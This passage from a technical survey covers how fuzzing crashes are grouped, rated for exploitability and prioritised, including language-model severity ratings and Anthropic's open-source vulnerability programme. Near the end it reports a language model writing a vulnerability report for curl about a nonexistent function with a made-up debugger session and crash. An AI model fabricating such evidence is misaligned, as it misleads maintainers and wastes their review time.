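Clustering can lose a rare bug even when it works well on common ones. Jiang and colleagues tested Igor on five bugs in tiffcp. When each bug had 100 inputs, Igor separated them almost perfectly. When the researchers cut one bug, CVE-2016-5314, to three inputs, Igor put those three into another bug's group.

Before clustering, Igor generates more inputs for any crash address that has fewer than ten. It runs AFL's crash exploration mode, which changes a crashing input to find others that also crash, until the address has at least 50. With 50 inputs instead of three, CVE-2016-5314 got its own group.

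The experiment covers one bug, and the remedy depends on the rare bug crashing at its own address. In cxxfilt, both inputs for bug G had stack hashes that also occurred with other bugs. If they also crashed at the same addresses as those bugs, there would already have been plenty of inputs there, and Igor would not have generated more. Crash exploration can also trigger a different bug, a risk that Jiang and colleagues point out when discussing other tools. It would be sensible to check the new crashes, for example by comparing their sanitizer reports with the original.

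### When the labels are in dispute

Igor's groups did not always match the public vulnerability records, and sometimes the records were wrong. CVE-2016-10269 is a single entry for tiffcp, but Igor split its 400 sampled inputs into two groups. Jiang and colleagues checked the code and found two separate vulnerabilities. The program calls similar functions before both crashes, which is probably why the developer who classified them treated them as one.

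Two catalogue entries for the audio program SoX covered crashes with different addresses and stack traces, but Igor put all 57 inputs into one group. A developer confirmed that both entries had the same cause. Two entries for char2svg also described a single vulnerability, which each entry's patch had only partly fixed.

A third case from char2svg is harder to settle. The FreeType library has six similar functions that validate tables in a font file, and all six failed to check properly whether a table was too short. A developer fixed five of them in one patch and the sixth ten days later. The first patch was incomplete, and another patch later completed it. The catalogue has three entries, one for each patch. Igor put all three in one group, and Jiang and colleagues argue that this is right because they share the same faulty condition. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge took the opposite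 view of a similar repeated mistake.

Such decisions also affect Igor's scores. Jiang and colleagues merged these labels after seeing that Igor had grouped the crashes together, so a disagreement that first counted as an error became a correct answer. Their reasons are good, but to avoid favouring the tool they would need to examine Igor's agreements with the catalogue just as closely. Herter and colleagues adopted the merged labels, so even their weaker figures for Igor benefit from the merge.

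### Reducing the program instead of the input

Igor looks for a simpler input without changing the program. *FuzzerAid* describes a method that reduces the program to a small piece of code that still crashes, called a fault signature.

To make a small program that reproduces a crash, the tool runs a crashing input and records which lines execute. It copies every function that contains one of these lines into a new program, adds the definitions it needs and compiles it. Then C-Reduce, a tool that shortens C programs, repeatedly removes code and checks that the same failure still occurs in the same place. For one null pointer error in w3m, this reduced about 80,000 lines to fewer than 100.

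The signature then serves as a test for other crashes. FuzzerAid runs each remaining input on the existing signatures, and if one fails with the same kind of error, at the same place and with the same stack trace, the input joins that signature's group. If none does, FuzzerAid builds a new signature. Different routes to a bug can produce several signatures, so the last step merges similar ones:

```
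similarity = (share of matching lines + share of common functions
              in the stack traces) / 2
```

FuzzerAid uses the edit distance between the code of two signatures to calculate the share of lines that match, and merges the signatures if that share is at least 0.7.

The test of FuzzerAid used 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs in four C programs. FuzzerAid made 55 signatures and merged them into 17 groups. No group contained crashes from more than one bug, but FuzzerAid left 25 crashes ungrouped because it failed to build a signature for them. On the same crashes, CERT BFF made 159 groups using five stack frames and 40 using one, and honggfuzz made 109. CERT BFF also merged the two libarchive bugs with either setting.

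These results are excellent, but the merging step looks fragile. Both surplus groups arose because signatures of one bug missed the 0.7 threshold by less than half a percent. The formula can also merge different bugs. In the small program described earlier, a freed pointer and an uninitialized pointer both reach `trigger`. If edits are counted in lines, two signatures of the freed pointer have a similarity of about 0.74. One of them has a similarity of about 0.75 with the signature of the uninitialized pointer, because their stack traces are identical and half of their lines match. The tool would therefore merge the two bugs, which the example presents as separate. Real signatures had between 52 and 340 lines, which leaves more room for differences to show.

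The crashes in the test may also have been easier to group than those from a real campaign. The researchers started from one known crash per bug and ran AFL's crash exploration for two hours, so all the crashes for a bug descend from the same input.

### Trying a fix to see which crashes stop

If a bug is whatever one minimal fix repairs, the most direct way to group crashes is to apply a fix and see which crashes stop. No fix exists at this stage, but *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) shows that a crude substitute can be good enough for grouping crashes.

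The tool generates trial fixes from templates. For a null pointer crash, it runs the crashing input in a debugger, finds the line that failed and checks which variable on that line is null. Just before that line, it inserts a check that ends the program if the variable is null. If no variable there is null, it moves back through the code and tries again. After recompiling, it confirms that the original input no longer crashes the program, then runs all the other crashing inputs. It groups the inputs that no longer crash.

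One of their examples is a bug in the database SQLite. The developers repaired it by checking for an error that an earlier function returned. The generated fix leaves that mistake in place and adds only this, much later in the program's run:

```
if (zSpan == NULL) { exit(101); }
```

This would be a poor repair, but it stops the same crashes as the developers' patch.

Buffer overflows need another approach, because the program often crashes long after the damage. The tool lists the calls to C library functions that copy data, such as `memcpy` and `strcpy`. Working backwards from the last call, it limits each in turn to copying very little (a single byte for `memcpy`) until the crash stops.

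Van Tonder and colleagues tried this on 18 null pointer errors and three overflows in six projects. For 19 of the 21 bugs, the generated fix sorted the crashes as precisely as the developers' own fix. SQLite, with 12 bugs in one version, and w3m, with four, were the hardest tests because a fix that was too broad could have stopped crashes from the other bugs. Across all the bugs, Honggfuzz left 1,037 duplicate reports, which the generated fixes reduced to two. Generating and checking a fix took 18 seconds on average, including recompiling.

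A trial fix works near the crash, so it shares some of the weaknesses of grouping by crash site. The check in SQLite would also stop crashes from any other mistake that leaves `zSpan` null at that point. For `open_record`, the tool would need a separate fix in each of the three functions that crash, if it had a template for freed memory at all. Someone has to write a template for each kind of bug, and van Tonder and colleagues covered only two kinds, leaving out many others such as endless recursion. As in the FuzzerAid test, the crashes for each bug came from changing one original input, which may have made them unusually alike.

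Finding the mistake behind a crash is related to grouping crashes but is a separate task. *AURORA* (2020) describes a tool that starts from one crash, generates many similar inputs, some that crash and some that don't, and looks for the behaviour that distinguishes them. This helps a developer understand one bug but doesn't group crashes, so the tool is most useful after grouping, when they have chosen a crash to investigate.

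### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they need and how long they take. The last column follows the comparison by Herter and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | Reported time | Bugs covered | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETracer | Memory dump, program files, debug symbols | 1.1 seconds per crash (median) | Most invalid memory accesses | No |
| Igor | Program and crashing inputs | 15 minutes per sampled input, plus recording | Any | Yes |
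| DeFault | Recordings of crashing and ordinary runs | Not measured in the rerun | Any | Only the version by Herter and colleagues |
| FuzzerAid | C source code and crashing inputs | Up to a minute per test run on a signature | Any | No |
| Trial fixes | Source code that compiles, crashing inputs | 18 seconds per fix, then one run per crash | Null pointers and some overflows | Yes |

Jiang and colleagues argue that Igor adds little computation, because reducing 5,531 inputs takes about 1,400 processor hours, less than 0.3% of the time spent on the fuzzing that produced them. That comparison is fair for a campaign of 58.7 processor years, but most campaigns are far shorter. Herter and colleagues would have needed about a week on their 24-core machine for the reduction step alone, whereas GPTrace sorted the same collection in about 40 minutes with a local model and scored better.

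For a large campaign, it makes more sense to start with a stack hash or GPTrace and keep the slower methods for groups that someone is about to investigate. Trial fixes suit this second step best, since they are quick and their code is public. If a fix for one group also stops the crashes in another, the two groups probably belong together. If some crashes in the first group continue, a developer should look at one of them, although they may come from the same bug crashing the program elsewhere.

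## Deciding which bugs to handle first

Grouping gives a developer a list of presumed bugs but doesn't rank them. Most developers want to start with the bugs that could do the most harm. For memory errors, that depends largely on exploitability, which Foote (2015), who wrote a tool that rates crashes, describes as how difficult it might be for an attacker to use the bug to gain control of the system. Writing a working exploit would prove that a bug is exploitable, but that can take a specialist days for a single bug, so tools that rate thousands of crashes look only at the program's state when it crashed.

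### Rating a crash by rules

According to CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first well-known tool of this kind was !exploitable, a Windows debugger command that Microsoft released in 2009. CERT brought the idea to Linux with the exploitable plugin for GDB, mentioned earlier for its two-part hash. CERT's *CERT Linux Triage Tools 1.0 Released* (2012) compares the plugin to !exploitable and to CrashWrangler, a similar tool for Apple computers. Both !exploitable and the plugin rate crashes as exploitable, probably exploitable, probably not exploitable or unknown.

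The plugin rates a crash in four steps:

1. Run the program on the crashing input in the debugger until it stops.
2. Compare the state of the program with an ordered list of rules, from the most dangerous to the least.
3. Add a tag for every rule that matches.
4. Take the rating from the most dangerous tag, and list the others below it.

A message on a Fedora mailing list shows the output for a small test program. The rating is PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE, and the main tag is DestAvNearNull, number 14 of 21, which means the program probably tried to write to an address near zero. The general tag for any invalid memory access, number 20, also matched but did not affect the rating.

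ISP RAS's *CASR* builds on the plugin's ideas. It also reads sanitizer reports and handles crashes in Python, Java and JavaScript programs. The source code of its library, *libcasr 2.13.1*, lists 75 kinds of crash and rates 18 of them EXPLOITABLE, 22 PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE and 34 NOT_EXPLOITABLE, leaving one undefined. The table shows some of the rules.

| What the program did | CASR's rating |
|---|---|
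| Crashed on a return instruction | EXPLOITABLE |
| Wrote to an invalid address | EXPLOITABLE |
| Wrote to an invalid address near zero | PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE |
| Read from an invalid address, near zero or not | NOT_EXPLOITABLE |
| Wrote past the end of a heap buffer | EXPLOITABLE |
| Read past the end of a heap buffer | NOT_EXPLOITABLE |
| Freed the same memory twice (sanitizer report) | NOT_EXPLOITABLE |

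A write to a bad address ranks high because the attacker may control where or what the program writes, and could then overwrite a pointer that the program later jumps to. An address near zero usually means the program used a null pointer, in which case the attacker has no influence over the address and the program simply stops. The FreeType crash shown earlier, which read one byte outside a heap buffer, would get the rating NOT_EXPLOITABLE.

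If a program crashes while loading a value from memory, CASR checks whether that value could later become the target of a jump or call, or the address of a write. If so, it raises the crash's rating to EXPLOITABLE.

### Why one crash is weak evidence

CASR rates any invalid access NOT_EXPLOITABLE when it has too little information about it, even though its description of that class of crash includes the words "Manual analysis is needed." It gives the same rating to programs that stopped themselves with an abort signal, even though its description of those crashes notes that such signals often indicate potentially exploitable conditions. A developer who filters out everything with this rating loses the doubtful cases along with the harmless ones.

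The rating can also depend on how the tool observed the crash. CASR rates a double free as NOT_EXPLOITABLE when a sanitizer reports it. Without a sanitizer, CASR puts a double free like the one in Insinuator's test program in a separate class, for errors that the C library's allocator detects, and rates that class PROBABLY_EXPLOITABLE.

The larger problem is that one bug can cause both mild and dangerous crashes. In the `open_record` example, suppose `print_record` and `compare_record` only read from the freed block, but `save_record` also writes to it to mark the record as saved. A sanitizer report from either of the first two functions is rated NOT_EXPLOITABLE, and a report of the write in `save_record` is rated EXPLOITABLE. A tool that keeps one crash per group may keep any of the three.

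Each sanitizer report covers only one error, which makes this worse. If an input causes an out-of-bounds read and would cause an out-of-bounds write a few instructions later, the rating depends only on the read.

Anthropic (2026) lists vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software on a public dashboard, which includes counterexamples in both directions. One is a write past the end of a 32-byte buffer in OpenSC, a smart card library, and another is a two-byte heap overflow in the cryptography library wolfSSL. CASR would give a sanitizer report of either write its highest rating, but the dashboard rates both as low severity. It rates reads outside a buffer in the image library OpenEXR and the subtitle library libass as high severity, along with three double frees. It also lists a critical flaw in wolfSSL that lets an attacker forge certificates. A program with this flaw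 accepts the forgery and continues normally, so there is no crash for CASR to rate.

These severities are judgements, but they show that a bug's consequences depend on much more than the failing instruction, including who can supply the input, whether the attacker chooses the bytes, and what lies next to the buffer.

Little published evidence shows that rule-based ratings predict real exploits. Foote warns that the plugin "has not been exhaustively tested". Its small test programs, most of them named after the tag they should receive, check whether the rules fire as Foote intended, but not whether attackers can exploit the bugs that the rules rate highly. Measuring that would require running the plugin on crashes from bugs with known exploits and from bugs that specialists had tried and failed to exploit. The second set is hard to build because a failed attempt doesn't prove that a bug can't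 be exploited.

#### SyzScope

*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured one half of this error, bugs that look mild but aren't. The tool starts from a Linux kernel bug on syzbot whose known crash suggests a low risk. It then automatically searches for worse things the same bug can do, such as letting an attacker redirect which code the kernel runs next or write to an arbitrary place in memory.

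Zou and colleagues analysed over a thousand seemingly low-risk bugs and found high-risk effects for 183, more than 15%. Some of the 183 still had no patch when the paper appeared. They point out that developers who don't know a bug's security impact may fix it late, and that the fix may then be slow to reach affected systems.

The true share is probably higher than 15%, because the search can miss worse crashes. The study covers only the kernel, so the figure may not hold for a small library. Still, it is a strong argument against discarding a group because its first crash was mild.

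Fuzzing teams can reduce this risk with tools they already have. They can rate every crash in a group instead of just one, which takes one run per crash, and give the group the worst rating. If the worst crash comes from a different bug than the others, the developer also learns that the group was mixed. When a group has only a few crashes, AFL's crash exploration mode, which Igor uses to multiply rare crashes, can produce more, and one of them may fail in a more dangerous way.

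### Showing different failures first

A developer who doesn't trust severity ratings can order crashes by variety instead. Chen, Groce and colleagues developed this approach for compiler fuzzers in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013). Many of the bugs that these fuzzers keep hitting are old, and nobody intends to fix them soon. In November 2012, GCC had 2,403 open bugs of at least normal severity, with a median age of well over two years. Chen and colleagues knew several compiler developers who had stopped using a productive fuzzer because sorting its output took too long.

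Their method needs a distance between any two test cases, for example the edit distance between their texts. It then builds the list in this way:

1. Put any test case first.
2. For each remaining test case, find its distance to the nearest one already on the list.
3. Add the test case for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is complete.

The six crashes from the earlier clustering example lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30 on a line. Starting with the crash at 0, the method proceeds as follows:

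```
on the list     distance to the nearest crash on the list    next
0               1:1   2:2   10:10   11:11   30:30            30
0, 30           1:1   2:2   10:10   11:11                    11
0, 30, 11       1:1   2:2   10:1                             2
```

If the crashes at 0 to 2 come from one bug, those at 10 and 11 from a second, and the one at 30 from a third, a developer sees all three bugs in the first three crashes. The crash at 30 comes second, whereas in a random order it would be as likely to come last as second. The method doesn't require choosing a number of groups or a threshold.

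The method can also push known bugs down the list. The developer first puts a few test cases from each known bug on the list, so anything similar to them comes late. If the team has already reported the bug that causes the crashes at 0 and 2, the order of the rest is 30, 11, 10, 1.

#### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested the method on old versions of GCC and of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. They separated GCC's crashes from its wrong-code bugs, in which the compiler finishes normally but the compiled program computes the wrong result. Before ranking, they shrank each test case automatically, typically by a factor of several hundred or more, and removed the resulting duplicates. The last column compares how many test cases a developer must read to see every bug.

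| Kind of failure | Test cases | Bugs | Best distance | Gain over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 704 | 11 | Text of test case and of compiler output | 32 times |
| GCC wrong code | 1,275 | 35 | Functions that the compiler executed | 2.6 times |
| SpiderMonkey | 1,749 | 28 | Text of test case and of engine output | 4.6 times |

For the GCC crashes, the first 15 ranked test cases covered all 11 bugs, while a random order needed 491. The wrong-code bugs were much harder. Even with ranking, a developer would have to read 460 test cases to see all of them. But ranking also improved the beginning of the list, which matters because few people read to the end. For SpiderMonkey, the first 15 ranked test cases showed 11 different bugs, compared with five in a random order.

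Clustering did worse, which is more surprising. Chen and colleagues first clustered the test cases and picked the most central one from each cluster. Every clustering missed at least three bugs for SpiderMonkey and at least 15 for the wrong-code data. Clustering was also slower, taking 228 seconds against 10 on the same SpiderMonkey data. Chen and colleagues suspect that clustering algorithms don't suit data in which many bugs have only one test case. Regehr, one of the paper's co-authors, adds in *Fuzzers Need Taming* that the clustering software was probably smoothing over outliers, which in fuzzing are likely to be the interesting cases. Bug G in cxxfilt, which has only two inputs, is such an outlier.

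The gains in the table come from the best of many distance functions. Chen and colleagues could identify it only because they knew the right answers, which a team with a new compiler would not. For GCC crashes the choice hardly mattered, since every bug appeared within the first 90 test cases with 58 of the 63 functions. For SpiderMonkey, seven functions did worse than a random order.

Shrinking the test cases first was essential. On the original SpiderMonkey files, even the best function needed 2,276 of 2,603 test cases to cover every bug. But 23% of the shrunk JavaScript files triggered a different bug from the original, so someone who looks only at the shrunk files could miss the original bug. For GCC, the bug changed in only 16 of 3,799 cases.

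Ordering crashes by variety does not take harm into account. The most unusual crash comes early whether it is a serious vulnerability or a harmless assertion in an obscure feature. The method is therefore best for a first look at a campaign, when the developer wants to know what kinds of bugs it contains. It could use any similarity measure from the earlier sections to compute the distance between crashes, including the one between GPTrace's vectors.

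### Severity ratings from language models

Language models can consider factors that the rules leave out, such as whether an attacker could supply the input. In STITCH, the triage agent that investigates each crash also records the type of bug, how much control an attacker has and how to trigger it. It uses these to assign one of three grades: p1 for security, p2 for stability, and p3 for misuse of the library or a false positive. Of the 3,371 crashes left after deduplication, it graded 178 as p1, 766 as p2 and 2,427 as p3.

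Grade p3 removes 72% of the crashes from the list, which accounts for most of the saving. In a test on 33 benchmark programs, Green and colleagues found that 70% of the bugs left after this filter were real. Most of the remaining false alarms were graded p2. The researchers noticed no obvious real bugs among the 221 crashes the agent had filtered out, but they don't describe a systematic check.

One crash in libjpeg-turbo, a popular image library, shows why it matters whether a crash is classed as a bug or as misuse. The documentation was slightly ambiguous about whether a certain flag could be used with an image transformation, and STITCH tried the combination. This caused a heap overflow that an attacker could control, and Green and colleagues think that it would probably let the attacker run code. The maintainers replied that the library did not allow the flag there, and corrected the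 documentation. But several projects on GitHub used the flag in exactly that way. A grade of p3 would be right from the maintainers' point of view but wrong for the users of those projects, and it would put the crash at the bottom of the list with 2,427 others.

STITCH's grades combine whether a report is real with how serious it is, while Anthropic's figures separate the two. Since early 2026, Anthropic has used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The model rates each finding's severity. A security firm then reproduces the finding, decides whether it is real and rates its severity again.

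Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4% of the total, or 69% of the real ones) as high or critical. The model was much better at judging whether a vulnerability was real than at judging its severity.

Newer figures, from the dashboard's update of 2 November 2026, look better. Of 6,376 findings of any severity that firms had reviewed, 94.2% were real. The dashboard also compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings:

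| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of the findings, and their ratings differed by at most one level for 97.9%. Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical.

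That figure is not comparable with May's 62.4%, because the table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger omits most false alarms, and because Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, it may also omit many real bugs that a firm had downgraded to medium. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by then, more than three times as many as the table contains. Claude also records its rating in the report before the firm reviews it, so a firm that sees the rating may tend to agree.

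In the table, firms agreed with 96% of Claude's "high" ratings but only 56% of its "critical" ratings. When they disagreed, they lowered the rating three times as often as they raised it. Anthropic attributes this to context about each project that the firms consider and Claude lacks. Rating a bug too low is a rarer mistake but does more damage to the ordering, because it pushes a serious bug down the list. Of the 438 findings Claude rated medium or low, the firms rated 38 (9%) high or critical.

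Maintainers disagree with Claude's severity ratings more than the firms do. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months after the project began. Among the findings that both rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there. As with STITCH and libjpeg-turbo, part of the gap reflects different standards. According to Anthropic, maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have. Someone deciding what to send to maintainers should expect them to treat many "high" findings as ordinary bugs.

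"Real" also has a loose meaning in these figures. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the share of true positives includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the maintainer won't fix. Garrity gives the example of curl, a tool for transferring data, whose developer received five findings from the model. Three were false alarms, one was a bug without security consequences, and one was a vulnerability.

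### Ordering five groups

Severity alone gives a poor order, since a critical finding that takes two hours to check and may be false can hold up several quick and certain ones. A simple score combines the three things that matter:

```
score = chance of being real × severity points / minutes to check
```

The score divides by time to minimise the total penalty for waiting, assuming each minute a group waits adds its weight (the top part of the formula) to the penalty. If A comes directly before B, B waits for the minutes that A takes, which adds weight(B) × minutes(A). The opposite order adds weight(A) × minutes(B). A should therefore come first if weight(A) / minutes(A) is larger than weight(B) / minutes(B). Applying this rule to every neighbouring pair sorts the whole list by score.

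In this invented example, a model has rated five groups, and the team has decided that low counts 1 point, medium 4, high 10 and critical 20:

| Group | Chance of being real | Severity | Minutes | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: write past a heap buffer | 0.90 | High | 60 | 0.150 | 2 |
| B: read through a null pointer | 0.95 | Low | 10 | 0.095 | 5 |
| C: certificate check that accepts forgeries | 0.60 | Critical | 120 | 0.100 | 4 |
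| D: read of freed memory | 0.90 | Medium | 30 | 0.120 | 3 |
| E: overflow after an unusual flag | 0.40 | High | 20 | 0.200 | 1 |

The order is E, A, D, C, B. Ranking by severity alone would put C first, and the reviewer would spend two hours on a finding with a 40% chance of not being a real problem.

If the program can also write to the freed memory on other inputs, as with many of SyzScope's bugs, the rating for D is too low. With a severity of high, D's score rises to 0.300 and D moves to the top. A reviewer who has one hour and follows the original order checks E, gets two thirds of the way through A and never reaches D. In the corrected order, the same reviewer finishes D and E in 50 minutes.

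If instead A is really a medium bug that was rated too high, its score drops to 0.060 and it belongs at the end. The original order puts it second, which delays D, C and B by an hour each.

A team can allow for the usual errors in ratings without knowing in advance which ratings are wrong. Anthropic's table shows how often the firms gave each severity rating to findings at each of Claude's ratings. Using the same points, a finding that Claude rates critical is worth 15.1 points on average, a high one 9.9, a medium one 4.6 and a low one 3.0. These values change the order to B, E, A, D, C.

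Group B moves from last place to first because firms rated three of Claude's 34 low findings critical. Three cases are too few to rely on, and without them B would come fourth. The table's bias towards findings that Anthropic chose to report also affects these averages. But B takes only ten minutes to check, so putting it first barely delays the other groups, whereas an error in C's rating can waste two hours.

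The estimates improve as reviewers work, so the team should recompute the scores after each group. For example, if a fix for A also stops the crashes in D, the reviewer can skip D. If the first few findings of one kind from a model turn out to be false, the team should lower the estimated chance that the model's other findings of that kind are real.

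## Passing findings to human reviewers

Someone now has to take the first group on the list and find out whether it is a real bug, what causes it and who can fix it. Suppose the group contains crashes in `print_record`, from the earlier example in which `open_record` frees a block of memory too early. The reviewer's work has six steps:

1. Reproduce the crash by running the saved input on a clean build of the current version.
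2. Find the cause. The sanitizer's trace for the free leads to `open_record`, and the reviewer reads the code to confirm that the free is a mistake.
3. Search for earlier reports and fixes. Someone may have reported the same bug as a crash in `save_record`, which a search for `print_record` would miss.
4. Judge the severity, including whether an attacker can supply the input and whether the program ever writes to the freed block.
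5. Write a report that lets a stranger repeat the first two steps.
6. Fix the bug, or send the report to a maintainer who can.

In Anthropic's open-source programme, outside security firms do the first five steps and the project's maintainers do the last. Maintainers usually repeat some of the earlier steps, since they have to decide whether to change the code.

### How long a review takes

The specialists working with Mu and colleagues needed eight hours on average to analyze a kernel bug, and they spent the largest share of that time finding the root cause and following the damaged data from there to the crash. They worked on fixed bugs and could read the patch, which the first reviewer of a new bug can't do. But they also had to explain why each bug had several titles, which an ordinary reviewer can skip. The whole analysis took about 2,400 person-hours, or 20 for each of the 120 bugs.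 Mu and colleagues don't explain the difference between 8 and 20 hours, but part of it may be peer review, because each specialist presented every bug they finished to the other four.

Jiang and colleagues spent about 30 person-days labelling the 254,000 crashing inputs from which they drew Igor's test data, also with the patches available. At eight hours a day, that is about three seconds per input but more than four hours for each of the 52 vulnerability entries. Understanding the bugs evidently took most of the time, so a tool that splits one bug into ten groups can take up far more of a reviewer's time than one that saves ten times as many crashes.

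Reports of bugs that don't exist also take time. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue of outside vulnerability reports. Submissions have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. At 24%, these reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, the full working time of about 15 engineers. Before the tenfold rise, even a 42% share would have taken only about 420 hours a month.

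Finding bugs has become very cheap. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes checking each finding, the labor would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and it is low compared with the times above. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, says each vulnerability report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a bug, the fix is usually quick.

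### The syzbot backlog

Backlogs existed before language models started finding bugs. In its first three years, syzbot produced more than 10 million crash reports, which its grouping rule reduced to 8,071 entries. Kernel developers couldn't keep up even with the reduced list. According to Jiang and colleagues, the list had 979 open bugs in late April 2021, the oldest from November 2017.

In the mailing-list thread *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?* (2022), kernel developer Eric Biggers counted 888 open syzbot reports in June 2022, 577 of them more than a year old. In 2026, the header on the dashboard page for syzbot's *intel-wired-lan subsystem*, which covers Intel's network drivers, listed 1,563 open bugs, 7,620 fixed and 19,929 invalid. An older copy of the header, on the page for syzbot's *rust subsystem*, listed 1,507 open, 6,659 fixed and 17,041 invalid. Between the two copies,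 3,849 reports left the open list, three quarters of them as invalid and one quarter as fixed, yet the list grew by 56. Syzbot can invalidate a report automatically, so an invalid report may still have described a real bug.

Among the bugs that developers had fixed by 2020, a third of the titles referred to a bug already listed under another title. If the same share applies to the open list, better grouping would shorten it but still leave more than 1,000 separate bugs.

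Some open reports describe bugs that somebody has already fixed. One message in the same thread cites "KMSAN: uninit-value in _mix_pool_bytes", which had been open for three years despite a fix. The title names a function in the kernel's random number generator, but the bug was in a driver for a USB network adapter, so a developer reading the title would have had little reason to connect it with the patch. The writer adds that such cases are very common among old reports and are hard and slow to identify.

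Other reports stay open because maintainers have decided not to work on them. In *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, Tso (2026), who maintains a Linux file system, explains why he gives most of syzbot's reports a low priority. The bugs he sees require administrator rights, or a deliberately corrupted disk image that someone mounts without checking it. They fall outside any threat model that he or the people who control his budget care about. He has no time to go through all the reports himself and would like syzbot to separate the bugs that matter from the rest.

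Handa (2026), who writes patches for bugs that syzbot reports, replies in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* that a minor bug in one part of the kernel can keep the fuzzer from discovering a critical one elsewhere. This is a good reason to fix common crashes, since a fuzzer that keeps hitting the same crash makes less progress, but a weaker reason to fix rare ones. The four open bugs on the page for Intel's drivers had caused between 6 and 26 crashes each in about three months, too few to hold up a fuzzer that runs continuously. Syzbot now gives bugs a priority label, but three of these four are labelled high, so the labels wouldn't help Tso much if other pages look the same.

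### Anthropic's findings, stage by stage

Outsiders can follow findings from discovery to repair in Anthropic's programme. The counts for 22 May come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), except for the figure of 1,129 reports sent without outside review, which comes from Anthropic's update of that day. The counts for 2 November come from Anthropic's dashboard. The last column shows the average weekly increase over the 23.4 weeks between the two dates.

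| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 89 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

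A candidate is a distinct, unchecked crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced. By November, 28,365 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor been sent directly to a maintainer, and the backlog was growing by about 360 a week. At the current pace of 191 reviews a week, the firms would need almost three years to clear it even if the models found nothing more.

Nobody knows how many of these candidates are real. The firms confirmed over 90% of the findings they reviewed, but the company Echo warned, according to Help Net Security, that those findings were probably not a random sample. Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones, and a candidate with a clear crash is easier to recognise as real than one suspected from reading the code.

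Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, but the table shows a second delay after it. By November, firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed reports had gone to maintainers. The other 4,147 include duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, since the firms count both as real. The rest are waiting to be sent, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. At the current rate of about 60 reviewed reports a week, sending all 4,147 would take more than a year.

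The rate of 149 reports a week is probably too low. According to Anthropic's notes on the dashboard, the November update reduced the number of reported findings because many were duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. The May count may still include such duplicates, in which case the real increase was larger.

### Why so few patches

Maintainers patched about 23 findings a week while 149 new ones arrived, so the number of reported but unpatched findings rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of reports they had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November, although they had had little time to answer some of the newest reports.

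In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

- The programme was new. Under its disclosure policy, maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, and most reports were much younger than that.
- The count misses some patches. A project may fix a bug without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself, which it does by scanning with Claude.
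- Maintainers were already overloaded, and the programme added to their load.

The first reason is now much weaker. If reports went out at a steady rate, about 3,200 of them were more than 90 days old by 2 November. Even if every patch belonged to one of those older reports, maintainers had patched only a fifth of them. The second reason is still valid, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many patches it misses. There would have to be several times as many missed patches as known ones to close the gap between reports and repairs.

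Anthropic also says that a high or critical bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched bugs, which in May were 75 of 530. It left out the hard bugs and those nobody had looked at, so bugs in a maintainer's queue really take much longer than two weeks to patch on average.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. According to Anthropic, open-source fixes are slower because they usually depend on volunteers and on an exchange of private reports. An enterprise tool also has many customers, each working on its own list, while one volunteer may be responsible for a library that much of the industry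 uses.

### What maintainers receive

At first, curl's problem was bad reports. Stenberg describes one that a language model wrote, in a confident and overly polite tone, about a function that doesn't exist. The model had also made up the debugger session, the crash and the register contents. Rejecting such reports many times a day wore the team down. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled them.

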